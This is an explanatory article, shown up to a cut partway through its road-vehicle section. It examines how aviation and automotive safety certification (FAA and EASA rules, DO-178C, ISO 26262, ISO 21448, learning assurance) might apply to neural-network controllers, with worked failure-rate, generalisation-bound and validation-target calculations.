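# Can statistical operating-envelope arguments certify machine-learned controllers?

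## What certification asks of a controller and what learning changes

A controller reads a machine's state and decides what its actuators do next. In most of today's aircraft and cars, engineers wrote the controller's rules by hand. A learned control policy instead uses a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters come from training on data or from trial and error in a simulator.

In certification, a manufacturer shows a regulator that a machine is safe enough for public use. The evidence usually includes a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the system can cause harm and how severe each would be, and a statement of the conditions in which the system will operate. The manufacturer also gives failure rates, meaning the probability of a specified harmful event per hour, mile or use. Together, these form a statistical operating-envelope argument that, under the stated conditions,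 the event happens less often than a given rate. Engineers developed this kind of argument for machines whose designers could explain every part. Regulators, statisticians and control engineers disagree about whether it also works for a controller whose behavior is learned rather than written by a person.

Suppose a neural network controls an airliner's pitch, the angle of its nose up or down. Fifty times a second it reads six numbers (airspeed, altitude, pitch angle, pitch rate, angle of attack and flap setting) and outputs a position for the elevator, the moving surface on the tail. Its designers trained it in a simulator, rewarding smooth flight, then stopped the training and copied the network into the flight computer. It has flown well in every test. A certifier will still want to know what a wrong output would do to the aircraft, how often one may occur, in which conditions that answer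 holds, and why anyone should believe that the design contains no mistake that the tests missed. Aviation has established ways to answer these questions for ordinary equipment, but with a learned controller, most of the difficulty is in the last one.

### Severity and probability in the aircraft rules

In the United States, the governing rule for large airliners is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness standards. Its current wording comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024 and brought the American text close to the European one. The FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives guidance on the accepted way to comply, but manufacturers may propose other methods.

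The scheme sorts "failure conditions", effects on the aircraft or on people that result from failures or errors, into five severity classes. The more severe the class, the rarer the condition must be. The last column of the table covers software.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed likelihood | Average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement | E |
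| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

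If the pitch network stops and a backup takes over, the crew has more to do and the failure condition might rate as major. If the network commands full nose-down just after take-off, the condition is catastrophic and must be extremely improbable, which the FAA defines as not expected to occur in the operating life of all aircraft of the type.

The FAA traces the one-in-a-billion limit to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. A new design should do no worse, so they allowed one severe accident from all systems combined per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets that total until every system on board has been analysed, so the officials assumed that an airliner has no more than a hundred catastrophic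 failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) repeats the derivation in its guidance to the counterpart rule, CS 25.1309, and concedes that the hundred was "assumed, arbitrarily".

The FAA does not treat the 10⁻⁹ figure as a target for accident rates. The figure applies only to hazards that statistics can control, and meeting it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. The agency has kept the figure because aircraft built by a method that combines it with a good deal of conservative design have proved acceptably safe in service. That record would give little support to a learned controller that came with a 10⁻⁹ calculation but without the rest of the method.

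Engineers calculate an aircraft's catastrophic failure rate from the measured failure rates of its parts, because checking it directly would mean observing an aircraft for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In one worked example from the FAA, a component fails 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, but its failure is catastrophic only if a second component has already failed unnoticed. On a 2.5-hour flight, the first component fails with probability 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. The second fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and its failure can go unnoticed for ten hours, so the probability that it has already failed is 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the two probabilities shows that both failures occur together on fewer than two flights in a trillion.

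Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two failures are independent. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however unlikely it is. If one wrong output from the pitch network can fly the aircraft into the ground, the design breaks this rule whatever the probability of that output. Running the same network on three flight computers does not help, because all three would make the same mistake on the same inputs.

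### Why software gets a level of rigour

This arithmetic suits things that break or wear out, and software does neither. A program with a mistake gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same inputs in the same internal state. The FAA accordingly distinguishes a failure, an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended, from an error, which includes mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. An error may cause a failure but does not count as one. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for avionics software, says the industry has no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

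Exhaustive testing would avoid the problem, and the FAA still accepts it for simple equipment. For complex systems it may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests. The pitch network has only six inputs, but a hundred values for each gives 10¹² combinations. A test rig running fifty per second would need more than six hundred years to test them all.

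Regulators therefore use development assurance instead of probability. Development assurance is planned and documented work to find and remove mistakes, and regulators require more of it when the consequences are worse. When EASA consulted on its proposal NPA 2016-07, Airbus objected that assigning development assurance levels is not a safety objective. EASA replied that, for development errors, "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, for example Development Assurance Level A.

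The accepted way to certify airborne software is to follow DO-178C, a standard published by RTCA in the United States and by EUROCAE in Europe as ED-12C. According to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the standard consists of objectives for each process in the software's life, activities that meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows they were met. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and Level D software must meet 26.

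Certification relies heavily on traceability. Engineers link each high-level requirement to detailed requirements, and each of those to specific lines of source code and to tests, so that an auditor can trace the links in either direction. To check the tests themselves, engineers measure structural coverage by running these requirements-based tests and recording which code runs. At Level C, every statement must run. Level B also requires every decision in the code to evaluate to both true and false, and Level A also requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains unintended code.

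None of this produces a failure rate. Certification treats Level A software as good enough for a 10⁻⁹ hazard by convention, and the support for that convention is the service record of aircraft built under it.

### The same question for a car's brakes

Cars follow a similar plan with a different first step. ISO 26262, the international standard on the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

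- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would do harm. E4 means more than a tenth of operating time.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At C1 at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than that.

Suppose a learned function commands a car's brakes, and the hazard is unwanted full braking at 120 km/h on a motorway with another car close behind. A rear-end collision at that speed can kill, so the severity is S3. Many cars spend well over a tenth of their operating time in fast traffic, so the exposure is E4. The driver behind has perhaps a second to react and often cannot, so the controllability is C3. Leaving aside the zero classes, the scales allow 36 combinations, and only S3 with E4 and C3 leads to the highest automotive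 safety integrity level, ASIL D. Lowering any one rating by a class reduces the level to C. Designers use this by capping the function's authority. If it can take only a little speed off the car before it releases the brakes, the severity may fall to S2 and the hazard to ASIL C. The same fault at walking pace in a car park may need only ordinary quality management, with no safety level at all.

The level then sets the rigour of development, much as it does in aviation, along with a target for random hardware faults, which for ASIL D is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. ISO 26262 rates controllability by the percentage of drivers who could avoid harm, whereas the FAA considers it infeasible to put numbers on crew error and gives credit for a pilot's action only where the crew can recognise the problem and has the capacity to deal with it. In a car with nobody at the wheel, controllability can no longer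 include a driver's response.

ISO 26262 also concerns malfunctions. A braking network that mistakes a bridge's shadow for a lorry, and brakes as its training led it to, has no fault in that sense. The industry has written further standards for such cases, including ISO 21448 (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise without a fault, and UL 4600, which covers the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

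### What learning breaks

The first thing lost with a learned controller is the ability to trace a requirement to the code that implements it. In a hand-written pitch law, a requirement such as "below 500 feet, never command more than five degrees of nose-down elevator" leads to a line or two of code that an auditor can point to. A neural network has no such line. The designers may have penalised steep commands during training, and the network may respect the limit in every test, but its behaviour comes from thousands of weights acting together. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges implicitly from training, without "shall" statements, and that humans cannot interpret the weights.

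A manufacturer could treat the weights as the detailed requirements and show that the code multiplies and adds exactly those numbers. That trace would be complete but nearly worthless, because the gap would remain one level up, between the weights and the requirement that a pilot cares about.

In ordinary software, structural coverage exposes what the tests have missed, but a simple neural network reaches full coverage too easily for this to work. Its code is a short loop that multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes them through a fixed curve and repeats this for the next layer. Practically any input runs all of it, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. The pitch network would reach it after one fiftieth of a second of flight.

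How well tests predict a network's behavior between the tested points depends on how quickly its output can change. Suppose the network's elevator command never changes by more than L degrees per knot of airspeed, with everything else held fixed. If engineers test every 10 knots, every untested speed is within 5 knots of a tested one, so the command there is within 5L degrees of a command they have observed. With L = 0.1, that bound is half a degree, and engineers can closely predict the command between tests. With L = 10, it is 50 degrees, roughly the elevator's whole travel, so the tests put no useful limit on the command at untested speeds. Training fits the network's output at the training points but does not by itself keep L small.

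Ordinary software can also change behavior abruptly. One misplaced comparison can make a program behave erratically at exactly 250 knots. But an engineer can find the comparison by reading the code, and the coverage rules require tests of both outcomes. Confidence about untested inputs has always come largely from reading the code, with tests as confirmation, and engineers cannot read a neural network this way.

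Unlike an image classifier, a controller has the added difficulty that its outputs affect its next inputs. A slightly wrong elevator command leads to a slightly unusual attitude, which may be further from anything in the training data, and the next command may then be worse.

### What carries over

Much of the old method still applies to learned controllers, because engineers do hazard analysis from the outside, by considering how a function can fail. The FAA notes that a system can be very complex inside while its possible malfunctions remain easy to predict. Its example is a windshear prediction system, which can give false alerts, mislead the crew or stop predicting, whatever its software looks like. The pitch network can likewise give no command, a stuck command or a wrong one. Engineers can rate the severity of each failure for every phase of flight without examining the network's internals,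 because a failure's severity doesn't depend on its cause.

Bezzecchi and colleagues agree that system-level safety assessment stays largely the same, with some added interpretation for machine learning, and that DO-178C still applies unchanged to the code that runs the trained network. They add a check, not needed for conventional software, that the installed network behaves like the trained one. Designers train networks on powerful machines with tools unsuited to a flight computer, and moving them to the aircraft can introduce small numerical differences. The processor still fails at a measurable rate. The ban on catastrophic single failures also still applies, and it pushes designers towards a separate safeguard such as a run-time monitor, which watches the policy or its surroundings and hands control to a backup when either nears its limits.

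A learned controller lacks the argument that the function itself is right. EASA proposes to supply it through "learning assurance", which means planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model. The statistical alternative is to measure how often the network goes wrong across the conditions it will meet, and treat the result like a component's failure rate. Regulators declined to do this for ordinary software, but the idea is not absurd, because a finished network either works or fails in any given set of conditions, and each set of conditions occurs with some frequency.

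### Envelope, profile and the two assumptions

The following terms make that idea precise.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | The set of conditions and system states for which someone makes a safety claim | The pitch network at 120 to 340 knots, from the ground to 40,000 feet |
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The written specification of an operating envelope, in road-vehicle and EASA documents | "Divided motorways, no ice, up to 120 km/h" |
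| Operational profile | The probability with which each condition inside the envelope occurs in use | Three flights in a thousand meet a crosswind above 20 knots at take-off or landing |
| Frozen policy | A learned policy whose parameters no longer change once it is in service | Every aircraft in the fleet flies with the same weights until the regulator approves new ones |
| Repeatability assumption | Future operation is a series of independent draws from the same operational profile that produced the evidence | Next year's landings come in the same mix of weather and runways as the landings in the test record |
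| Bounded-variability assumption | Conditions, disturbances and changes in the profile stay within stated limits, and the policy does not behave very differently between tested points | Gusts stay below the design gust, and the elevator command shifts by less than half a degree between neighbouring test speeds |

EASA uses "ODD" for the machine-learning component and "operational domain" for the whole system. For ordinary equipment, the FAA takes the envelope from the flight manual, including its emergency procedures. It then adds the turbulence, lightning and precipitation that the aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet, up to a severity set by standards and precedent.

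Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, treat an ODD as an operational profile with the probabilities left out. Once the probabilities are in, they can define the chance of failure in a randomly chosen scenario:

θ = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx

Here x is a scenario, p(x) is its probability density under the operational profile, and I(x) is 1 if the system fails in that scenario and 0 otherwise. Suppose the pitch network fails in half of all flights with a crosswind above 20 knots and never otherwise. If three flights in a thousand meet such a crosswind, θ is 0.0015 per flight. If the aircraft moves to a windy island where thirty flights in a thousand do, θ rises tenfold, although the network's weights have not changed. A failure rate therefore depends on both the policy and the operational profile, and a claim about it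 is incomplete unless it specifies both.

The profile is often the less certain half. For flight conditions that call for a stall warning, the FAA lists a figure of 10⁻² per flight from in-service observation and one of 4 × 10⁻⁶ from a Dutch study it sponsored. They differ by a factor of 2,500. For some conditions, such as icing worse than the aircraft's certified limits, the agency has no accepted figure, and applicants must assume a probability of 1 or justify a lower one.

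Freezing the policy keeps I(x) fixed while engineers gather evidence about it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA separates "learned" systems from "learning" ones, which keep adapting in service, and that its first approvals will cover only the former. Manufacturers will want to retrain, however. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes that engineers may retrain whenever new operational data comes in, and that each round raises new certification questions. Strictly, the test record of the old weights describes a different function from the retrained policy.

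The assumptions of repeatability and bounded variability are older than machine learning. The FAA uses a form of repeatability when it calculates hourly probabilities as if an aircraft's life were a sequence of average flights, normally with constant component failure rates. Its limits on the severity of weather are a form of bounded variability. Zhao and colleagues warn that a constant failure probability and independence between events may not hold for automated vehicles, because developers update the software and surroundings change, but they consider the simplification useful in practice.

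Being wrong about either assumption has worse consequences when the controller is learned. A pump that runs somewhat hotter than its designers planned will usually fail somewhat more often, and engineers can allow a margin for that. But a network operating just outside its training conditions may work perfectly or fail every time, and engineers cannot predict which from its record inside those conditions.

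## Aviation's answer: declare the domain and control the learning process

A manufacturer that cannot predict how a network will behave outside its training conditions can define those conditions, collect data that covers them and keep the aircraft within them. EASA has based its approach to machine learning on this idea, as has a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, which has been working on the subject since 2019.

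The aviation case starts from the fact that a frozen policy is a fixed function, like any other program. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the SAE International and EUROCAE committee's presentation to the FAA, treats a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. The mistakes come from different sources, since a programmer might write the wrong comparison, while a learning team might collect no data on crosswind landings or let test data into the training set. Engineers can look for those mistakes as methodically as they look for bad code. If designers declared a network's domain, covered that domain with data and checked the learning process, the network would deserve the kind of confidence that DO-178C gives to hand-written software. EASA calls this approach learning assurance.

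Engineers draw conventional development as a V, running down from requirements to code and back up through tests. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024), Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues at EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software, draw a W instead. Developers go down through data preparation and training, then climb halfway back to check the trained model. They go down again to install it on the flight computer, then climb to verify the installed model, the data and finally the requirements of the whole system. EASA and Daedalean developed the process in two projects between July 2019 and May 2021, using one network that guides an aircraft to a runway and another that spots nearby traffic.

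### Declaring the domain

EASA first asks for an operational domain that the system's users can follow and an ODD that gives a range and a probability distribution for each of the learned component's parameters. EASA leaves the method to the applicant, so Werner, Christensen and colleagues developed one at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and tried it on a collision-avoidance system (*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, 2026).

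Their example, PyCASX, is a research system modelled on ACAS X, which advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft on a collision course. ACAS X looks up its advice in a precalculated table that is hard to fit on certified flight computers. PyCASX compresses the table into neural networks, one for vertical advice and one for horizontal. Some of Werner and colleagues' specifications for the vertical network appear below.

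| Quantity | Whole system (operational domain) | Vertical network (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Height difference only, −10,000 to 10,000 ft |
| Vertical rate, each aircraft | −5,000 to 5,000 ft per minute | The same |
| Horizontal airspeed, each aircraft | 0 to 600 knots | Not used |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | Not listed | 0 to 60 seconds |
| Climb or descent the aircraft must be able to reach | At least 2,000 ft per minute | The same |
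| Traffic density | At most 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile | Not listed |
| Weather | Adverse conditions excluded | Not listed |
| Pilot reaction time | Not listed | 0 seconds |
| GPS error | Not listed | None |

The height range shows how a limit on the system becomes a limit on the network. Vertical advice depends on the difference in height between the aircraft, not on altitude. If two aircraft each climb or descend toward the other at 5,000 feet per minute, they close 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, so the difference runs from −10,000 to 10,000 feet. The horizontal network's maximum distance of 122,000 feet fits the same arithmetic, because two aircraft flying head-on at 600 knots each close that distance, about 20 nautical miles, in a minute.

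Some of the ranges are simplifications. Werner and colleagues set the pilot's reaction time to zero, following earlier research on these networks. If a pilot took five seconds, the two aircraft in the fastest vertical encounter would close by more than 800 feet before the manoeuvre began. The team also assumes perfect GPS, arguing that only uncommon causes, such as solar storms, produce large errors at high altitude. Excluding adverse weather simplifies the safety claim, but it means the crew may not use the system in a storm.

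The table format gives each quantity its own range and includes every combination, so the specification covers an aeroplane at 66,000 feet with zero airspeed. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their format cannot make the limit on one quantity depend on another, or express conditions that change over time.

The column for distributions matters more for a statistical argument. The vertical network's ODD has sixteen attributes. Seven have a single fixed value, and Werner and colleagues left the distributions of the other nine blank, to be filled in once developers have collected the data. The missing distributions are the operational profile, the part of a failure rate that depends on use. If developers fill in the column from their own dataset, it will describe that dataset, and somebody will still have to show that real traffic matches it.

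There is also no mechanical test for whether a list of parameters is complete, and EASA expects subject-matter experts to review it. For the same collision-avoidance task, a consortium working for EASA listed six parameter ranges but did not specify an aircraft type. Werner and colleagues object that such a list allows helicopters into the data, and that nobody can monitor an omitted parameter in service.

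### Covering the domain with data

Developers next build three datasets: one for training, one for choosing between versions of the network (validation) and one for the final test. They must show that the data are complete, with examples from every part of the domain, and representative, with conditions in the same proportions as in service. These requirements can conflict. If three landings in a thousand have a strong crosswind, a representative set of 10,000 landings contains only thirty crosswind landings, so developers add simulated ones.

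The added landings make the raw failure rate in testing differ from the rate expected in service. Suppose half the test landings have a strong crosswind, and the pitch network fails on 1% of those and on none of the rest. Its raw failure rate is 0.5%. Weighted by the real proportion of strong crosswinds, 0.3%, its failure rate is 0.003%. The correction is simple, but it needs the same profile that Werner and colleagues left blank.

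EASA commissioned a two-year study of these questions from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Their findings appear in the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final report*, from May 2024. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and drew on more than 80 references to find ways of assessing them. It then tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, on larger ones and finally on three aviation tasks:

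- transcribing air traffic control speech, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong;
- finding damage on aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy;
- collision avoidance for drones, where the network should reproduce the whole lookup table.

The methods were informative for tabular and image data but not for speech, and none could isolate even a subset of the factors. An applicant can therefore show that engineers examined the data in several ways, and experts can judge the result, but no tool produces a coverage figure that a regulator could compare with a threshold.

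Collision avoidance is unusually easy to verify. The network has only a handful of inputs, and the table gives the right answer for every listed encounter, so developers can check the network against all of them. PyCASX also stores corrections wherever the network departs from the table. Most controllers have no comparable table of right answers.

### Training, testing and the generalisation gap

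Before training starts, developers fix the performance measures, the candidate network designs, how they will choose between them and the computers they will use. They then alternate training and validation until they have selected one model. They use the test set only after that, to measure how well the network generalises, meaning how well it performs on examples it has not learned from.

A generalisation bound puts a limit on the gap between measured and true performance. The simplest one comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. For one finished network and n independent test examples, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

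√( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 10,000 examples give a margin of 1.2 percentage points. The size of the network does not appear in the formula, because the test data played no part in making it. If developers try a hundred networks on the same test set and keep the best, δ has to stretch over all hundred and the margin grows to 1.9 points. Cima and colleagues accordingly require tight control over any repeated use of the test set.

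Developers would also like a bound from the training data, which are far more plentiful. Here they must allow for every network that training might have produced. If b bits store the weights, there are at most 2ᵇ such networks, and the margin becomes

√( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

For a pitch network with 4,000 weights of 8 bits each and ten million independent training examples, the margin is about 3.3 percentage points. For an image network with 40 million weights and the same amount of data, it is 333 points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

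Much sharper bounds than this one exist, but the MLEAP Consortium found the same pattern when it tried a selection of them on the aviation tasks. The bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones, and some measures in the literature even improved as generalisation got worse. The consortium also tried two ways of compensating for unbalanced data in the collision-avoidance task, and neither clearly improved generalisation.

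A controller's data also contain fewer independent examples than readings, because successive readings from one flight depend on each other. A three-minute approach at fifty readings per second produces 9,000 readings, so ten million readings amount to only about 1,100 approaches. With 1,100 in place of ten million in the second formula, the bound for the small pitch network also passes 100 points. The first bound is still meaningful, at 3.7 points for 1,100 test approaches. That is respectable for a machine-learning benchmark but far from the rates in the aircraft rules.

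### Robustness and the flight computer

A model can perform well on average and still change its output sharply between neighbouring inputs, so EASA also asks for evidence that it is stable when ordinary inputs vary a little, and robust when inputs are noisy, extreme or outside the expected conditions. The MLEAP Consortium compared three families of method. Statistical testing is the simplest to apply, but there are soon too many possible inputs to sample them all. Formal methods can prove a property, such as a limit on how far the output moves, but mostly only in a small region around a chosen input. Trials and expert judgement need a working system and give the least confidence. The consortium recommends combining the three. In the first section's terms, formal methods can establish a small L around particular test points, but evidence about the space between those regions still depends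 on sampling.

Developers then transfer the network to the flight computer, often after shrinking it to fit. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that the performance guarantees still hold after this change. Engineers therefore repeat the performance tests on the installed version and run the usual checks on running time and memory. They separately confirm that the data match the requirements and that the team used the data properly throughout.

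The process continues after approval. Cima and colleagues say that performance on unseen data requires inputs that fit the distribution identified during development. A run-time monitor can compare each input with its declared range, but it would not catch the first section's move to a windy island, where crosswinds are ten times as frequent and each is still within limits. Detecting that change takes records from many flights. EASA (2026) advises other aviation authorities to ask applicants how they will detect such drift in the data, declining performance and unexpected behaviour.

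### Where the rules stand

EASA published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of its concept paper, in March 2024. It sets objectives for applicants to work towards until binding rules exist. The levels describe how people and the system share the work. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system cooperates with one and may act under that person's oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

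| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA published it on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 | General requirements for AI at Levels 1 and 2 |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | EASA published it on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning, frozen after training, up to Level C |
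| Reinforcement-learning gap analysis for ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, with a target date of 30 June 2027 | What the standard lacks for learning by trial and error |

The first entry is a formal rule proposal that EASA wrote in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that produced the pitch network, is added only in the new concept paper. That paper also considers operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

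ED-324/ARP6983 is the industry standard that the SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing to accompany DO-178C. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the end of the year as the target. Applicants must still do a hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment calls for anything above Level C, the level for major failure conditions. The committee presents this limit as a guard against "novelty uncertainties".

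The committee also had reason to postpone reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, developers have pairs of inputs and correct outputs and can set some aside for testing. In reinforcement learning, they usually have a score instead of correct outputs, and the policy's own actions determine which states it visits. If developers change the policy, it visits different states, so the old test set no longer represents its operation. The collision-avoidance networks don't have this problem because they copy a table that engineers worked out beforehand.

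The FAA has also examined the W-shaped process. In 2022 it published a report on a neural network that guides light aircraft to a runway. According to Daedalean, its partner, the work included flight tests and an assessment of whether the process could satisfy the FAA's intent. EASA has gone on to turn its guidance into rules specific to AI. The two agencies take similar positions on frozen policies, which the FAA plans to approve first, and the joint committee offers them a common standard.

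### What has reached certification

EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) records that applicants in recent certification projects had proposed systems containing a neural network. EASA responded with a special condition for small aeroplanes. A special condition is an extra requirement for features that the existing rules do not cover, and this one requires applicants to meet each applicable objective in the concept paper. EASA gave the narrow reason that the existing rules were inadequate on explainability and ethics, and it did not add a new failure-rate rule for neural networks.

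EASA has since confirmed that it applies its concept papers to certification projects in this way, but applying them to a project does not mean approving it. When EASA described its programme to Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026, it listed guidance, research and proposed rules but no certified learned system. It described uses in aircraft certification, such as assistance to aircrew, as under exploration. The projects on show that month had similar roles. Ryan describes a cockpit system that helps crews compare options, and its developer stresses that the pilot remains the decision-maker. None of this is a precedent for a learned controller that moves the elevator itself.

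### A process without a failure rate

A manufacturer could carry out every step of the W correctly and still not know how often its network will fail. Test scores are measured in errors per example, while the aircraft rules are written in failures per flight hour, and converting one into the other requires knowing which errors do harm. The MLEAP Consortium raises this about its own target of 95% accuracy, asking how the 5% of errors are distributed. Suppose two runway-finding networks both score 95%. One misses scattered single frames, which the tracking software smooths over. The other misses every frame when the runway is covered in snow, which can lead to the loss of an aircraft.

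Regulators can reply that they have never had a failure rate for design errors, even in Level A software. Learning assurance requires more measurement than DO-178C does, since it includes a performance test against a declared domain. EASA also wants the effort to match the risk and how much people rely on the system. At Level C, a network failure should reduce the safety margin but not cause the loss of the aircraft, and monitoring in service should reveal mistakes that the process missed.

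The comparison with ordinary software holds only in part, because learning assurance has no service record yet and nobody can check a network by reading its weights. The committee's limit at Level C is a reasonable response. It is also a concession, because the committee does not yet claim that its process can support a function whose failure would be catastrophic. A supervised pitch network might qualify if an independent backup kept its worst failure to the major class. The same network trained by trial and error would have to wait for a later issue of the standard.

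## The road-vehicle answer: search for hazardous conditions and argue a safety case

Learning assurance begins with a declared domain, which is hard to define for a public road. PyCASX reads a few numbers with known limits, but a car's camera may show a mattress, a loose horse or a road worker waving traffic the wrong way, and nobody can write a table of ranges that covers all such cases. The committees behind the road-vehicle standards therefore put most of their effort into a search in which engineers look for conditions that a system handles badly, deal with as many as they can, and then argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

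In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched its label for her among vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and it discarded the record of her movement each time, so it kept predicting the wrong path. Its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the test driver was looking at a phone. No part of the car had broken, so an ISO 26262 analysis, which concerns malfunctions, would have found little.

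The standards bodies expect most harm from learned driving to come from misjudgments rather than hardware faults. Dangerous hardware faults should be very rare in a function built to ASIL D, while perception software makes routine errors that usually cause no harm. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) offers an analogy in which ISO 26262 covers the car and the newer standard, ISO 21448, covers the driver.

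This approach also suits neural networks better than traceability does, because engineers can find hazardous conditions without examining the network's weights. For example, they can discover that a network brakes for the shadow a bridge casts when the sun is low. They can then retrain the network, keep the car off that road at that hour, or count how often the situation arises.

### How ISO 21448 organises the search

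ISO published the standard in 2022 as *Safety of the Intended Functionality* (SOTIF). It describes accidents using three linked terms. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the system's specification or performance, such as Uber's failure to account for jaywalkers. A triggering condition is the feature of a scenario that exposes the weakness, here a person wheeling a bicycle across the road. The result is hazardous behaviour, here a failure to brake in time.

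Engineers start by describing the function, its ODD and the known limits of its sensors. They then analyze the hazards, rating severity and controllability much as they would under ISO 26262 but without assigning an ASIL. For each hazard that could hurt someone, they set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk they will tolerate. Next they look for triggering conditions, using accident databases, sensor physics, field data and their imagination. They change the design, test it against the known conditions, and run it in conditions that nobody picked in advance. After release they watch for surprises and repeat the process when they find one.

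The standard sorts all possible scenarios into four areas. For the motorway braking network, they might contain the following.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low sun behind a bridge, where the network brakes for a shadow | A dry road in daylight with light traffic |
| Unknown | A polished tanker lorry whose reflections the network takes for an oncoming car, and which nobody has tested | A wet road at dusk, which nobody has tested and the network handles well |

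If a test driver meets the polished tanker, the scenario moves from unknown to known, but the car is not yet any safer. Retraining may then make the scenario harmless, or the engineers may decide that polished tankers are rare enough to leave the behaviour alone. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with because engineers cannot count what they have not found, although statisticians have ways of estimating how many remain.

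To deal with those, the standard has engineers turn each acceptance criterion into a validation target, an amount of testing that would show that the criterion holds. Suppose the maker of the braking network will accept one injury per ten million hours from unnecessary hard braking, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Another car is following too closely for 10% of the time, its driver fails to stop in 10% of those cases, and 10% of the resulting collisions injure someone. One unnecessary braking in a thousand then causes an injury, so the network may brake without cause at most 10⁻⁴ times per hour:

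10⁻⁷ ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁴ per hour

If no such braking occurs in T hours of representative driving, the rate is below 3/T with 95% confidence. The validation target is therefore 30,000 hours without such braking, or 3.6 million kilometres at 120 km/h. Testing for the injuries themselves would take 30 million hours.

The thousandfold saving depends on the three factors. Suppose the network mostly brakes for bridges, and most of those bridges are on crowded urban motorways where a car is following too closely half the time. The injury rate is then five times what the calculation allowed, and the 30,000 hours would not reveal this unless somebody also recorded the traffic behind.

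### Working out the risk of a missed obstacle

The opposite error, failing to brake for a real object, allows a fuller calculation. Vaicenavicius and colleagues consider a deliberately simple case in which a car drives at constant speed along a straight single-lane road with occasional stationary objects. The perception system estimates the distance to the nearest object several times a second, and when an estimate falls below a threshold, the car brakes as hard as the surface allows.

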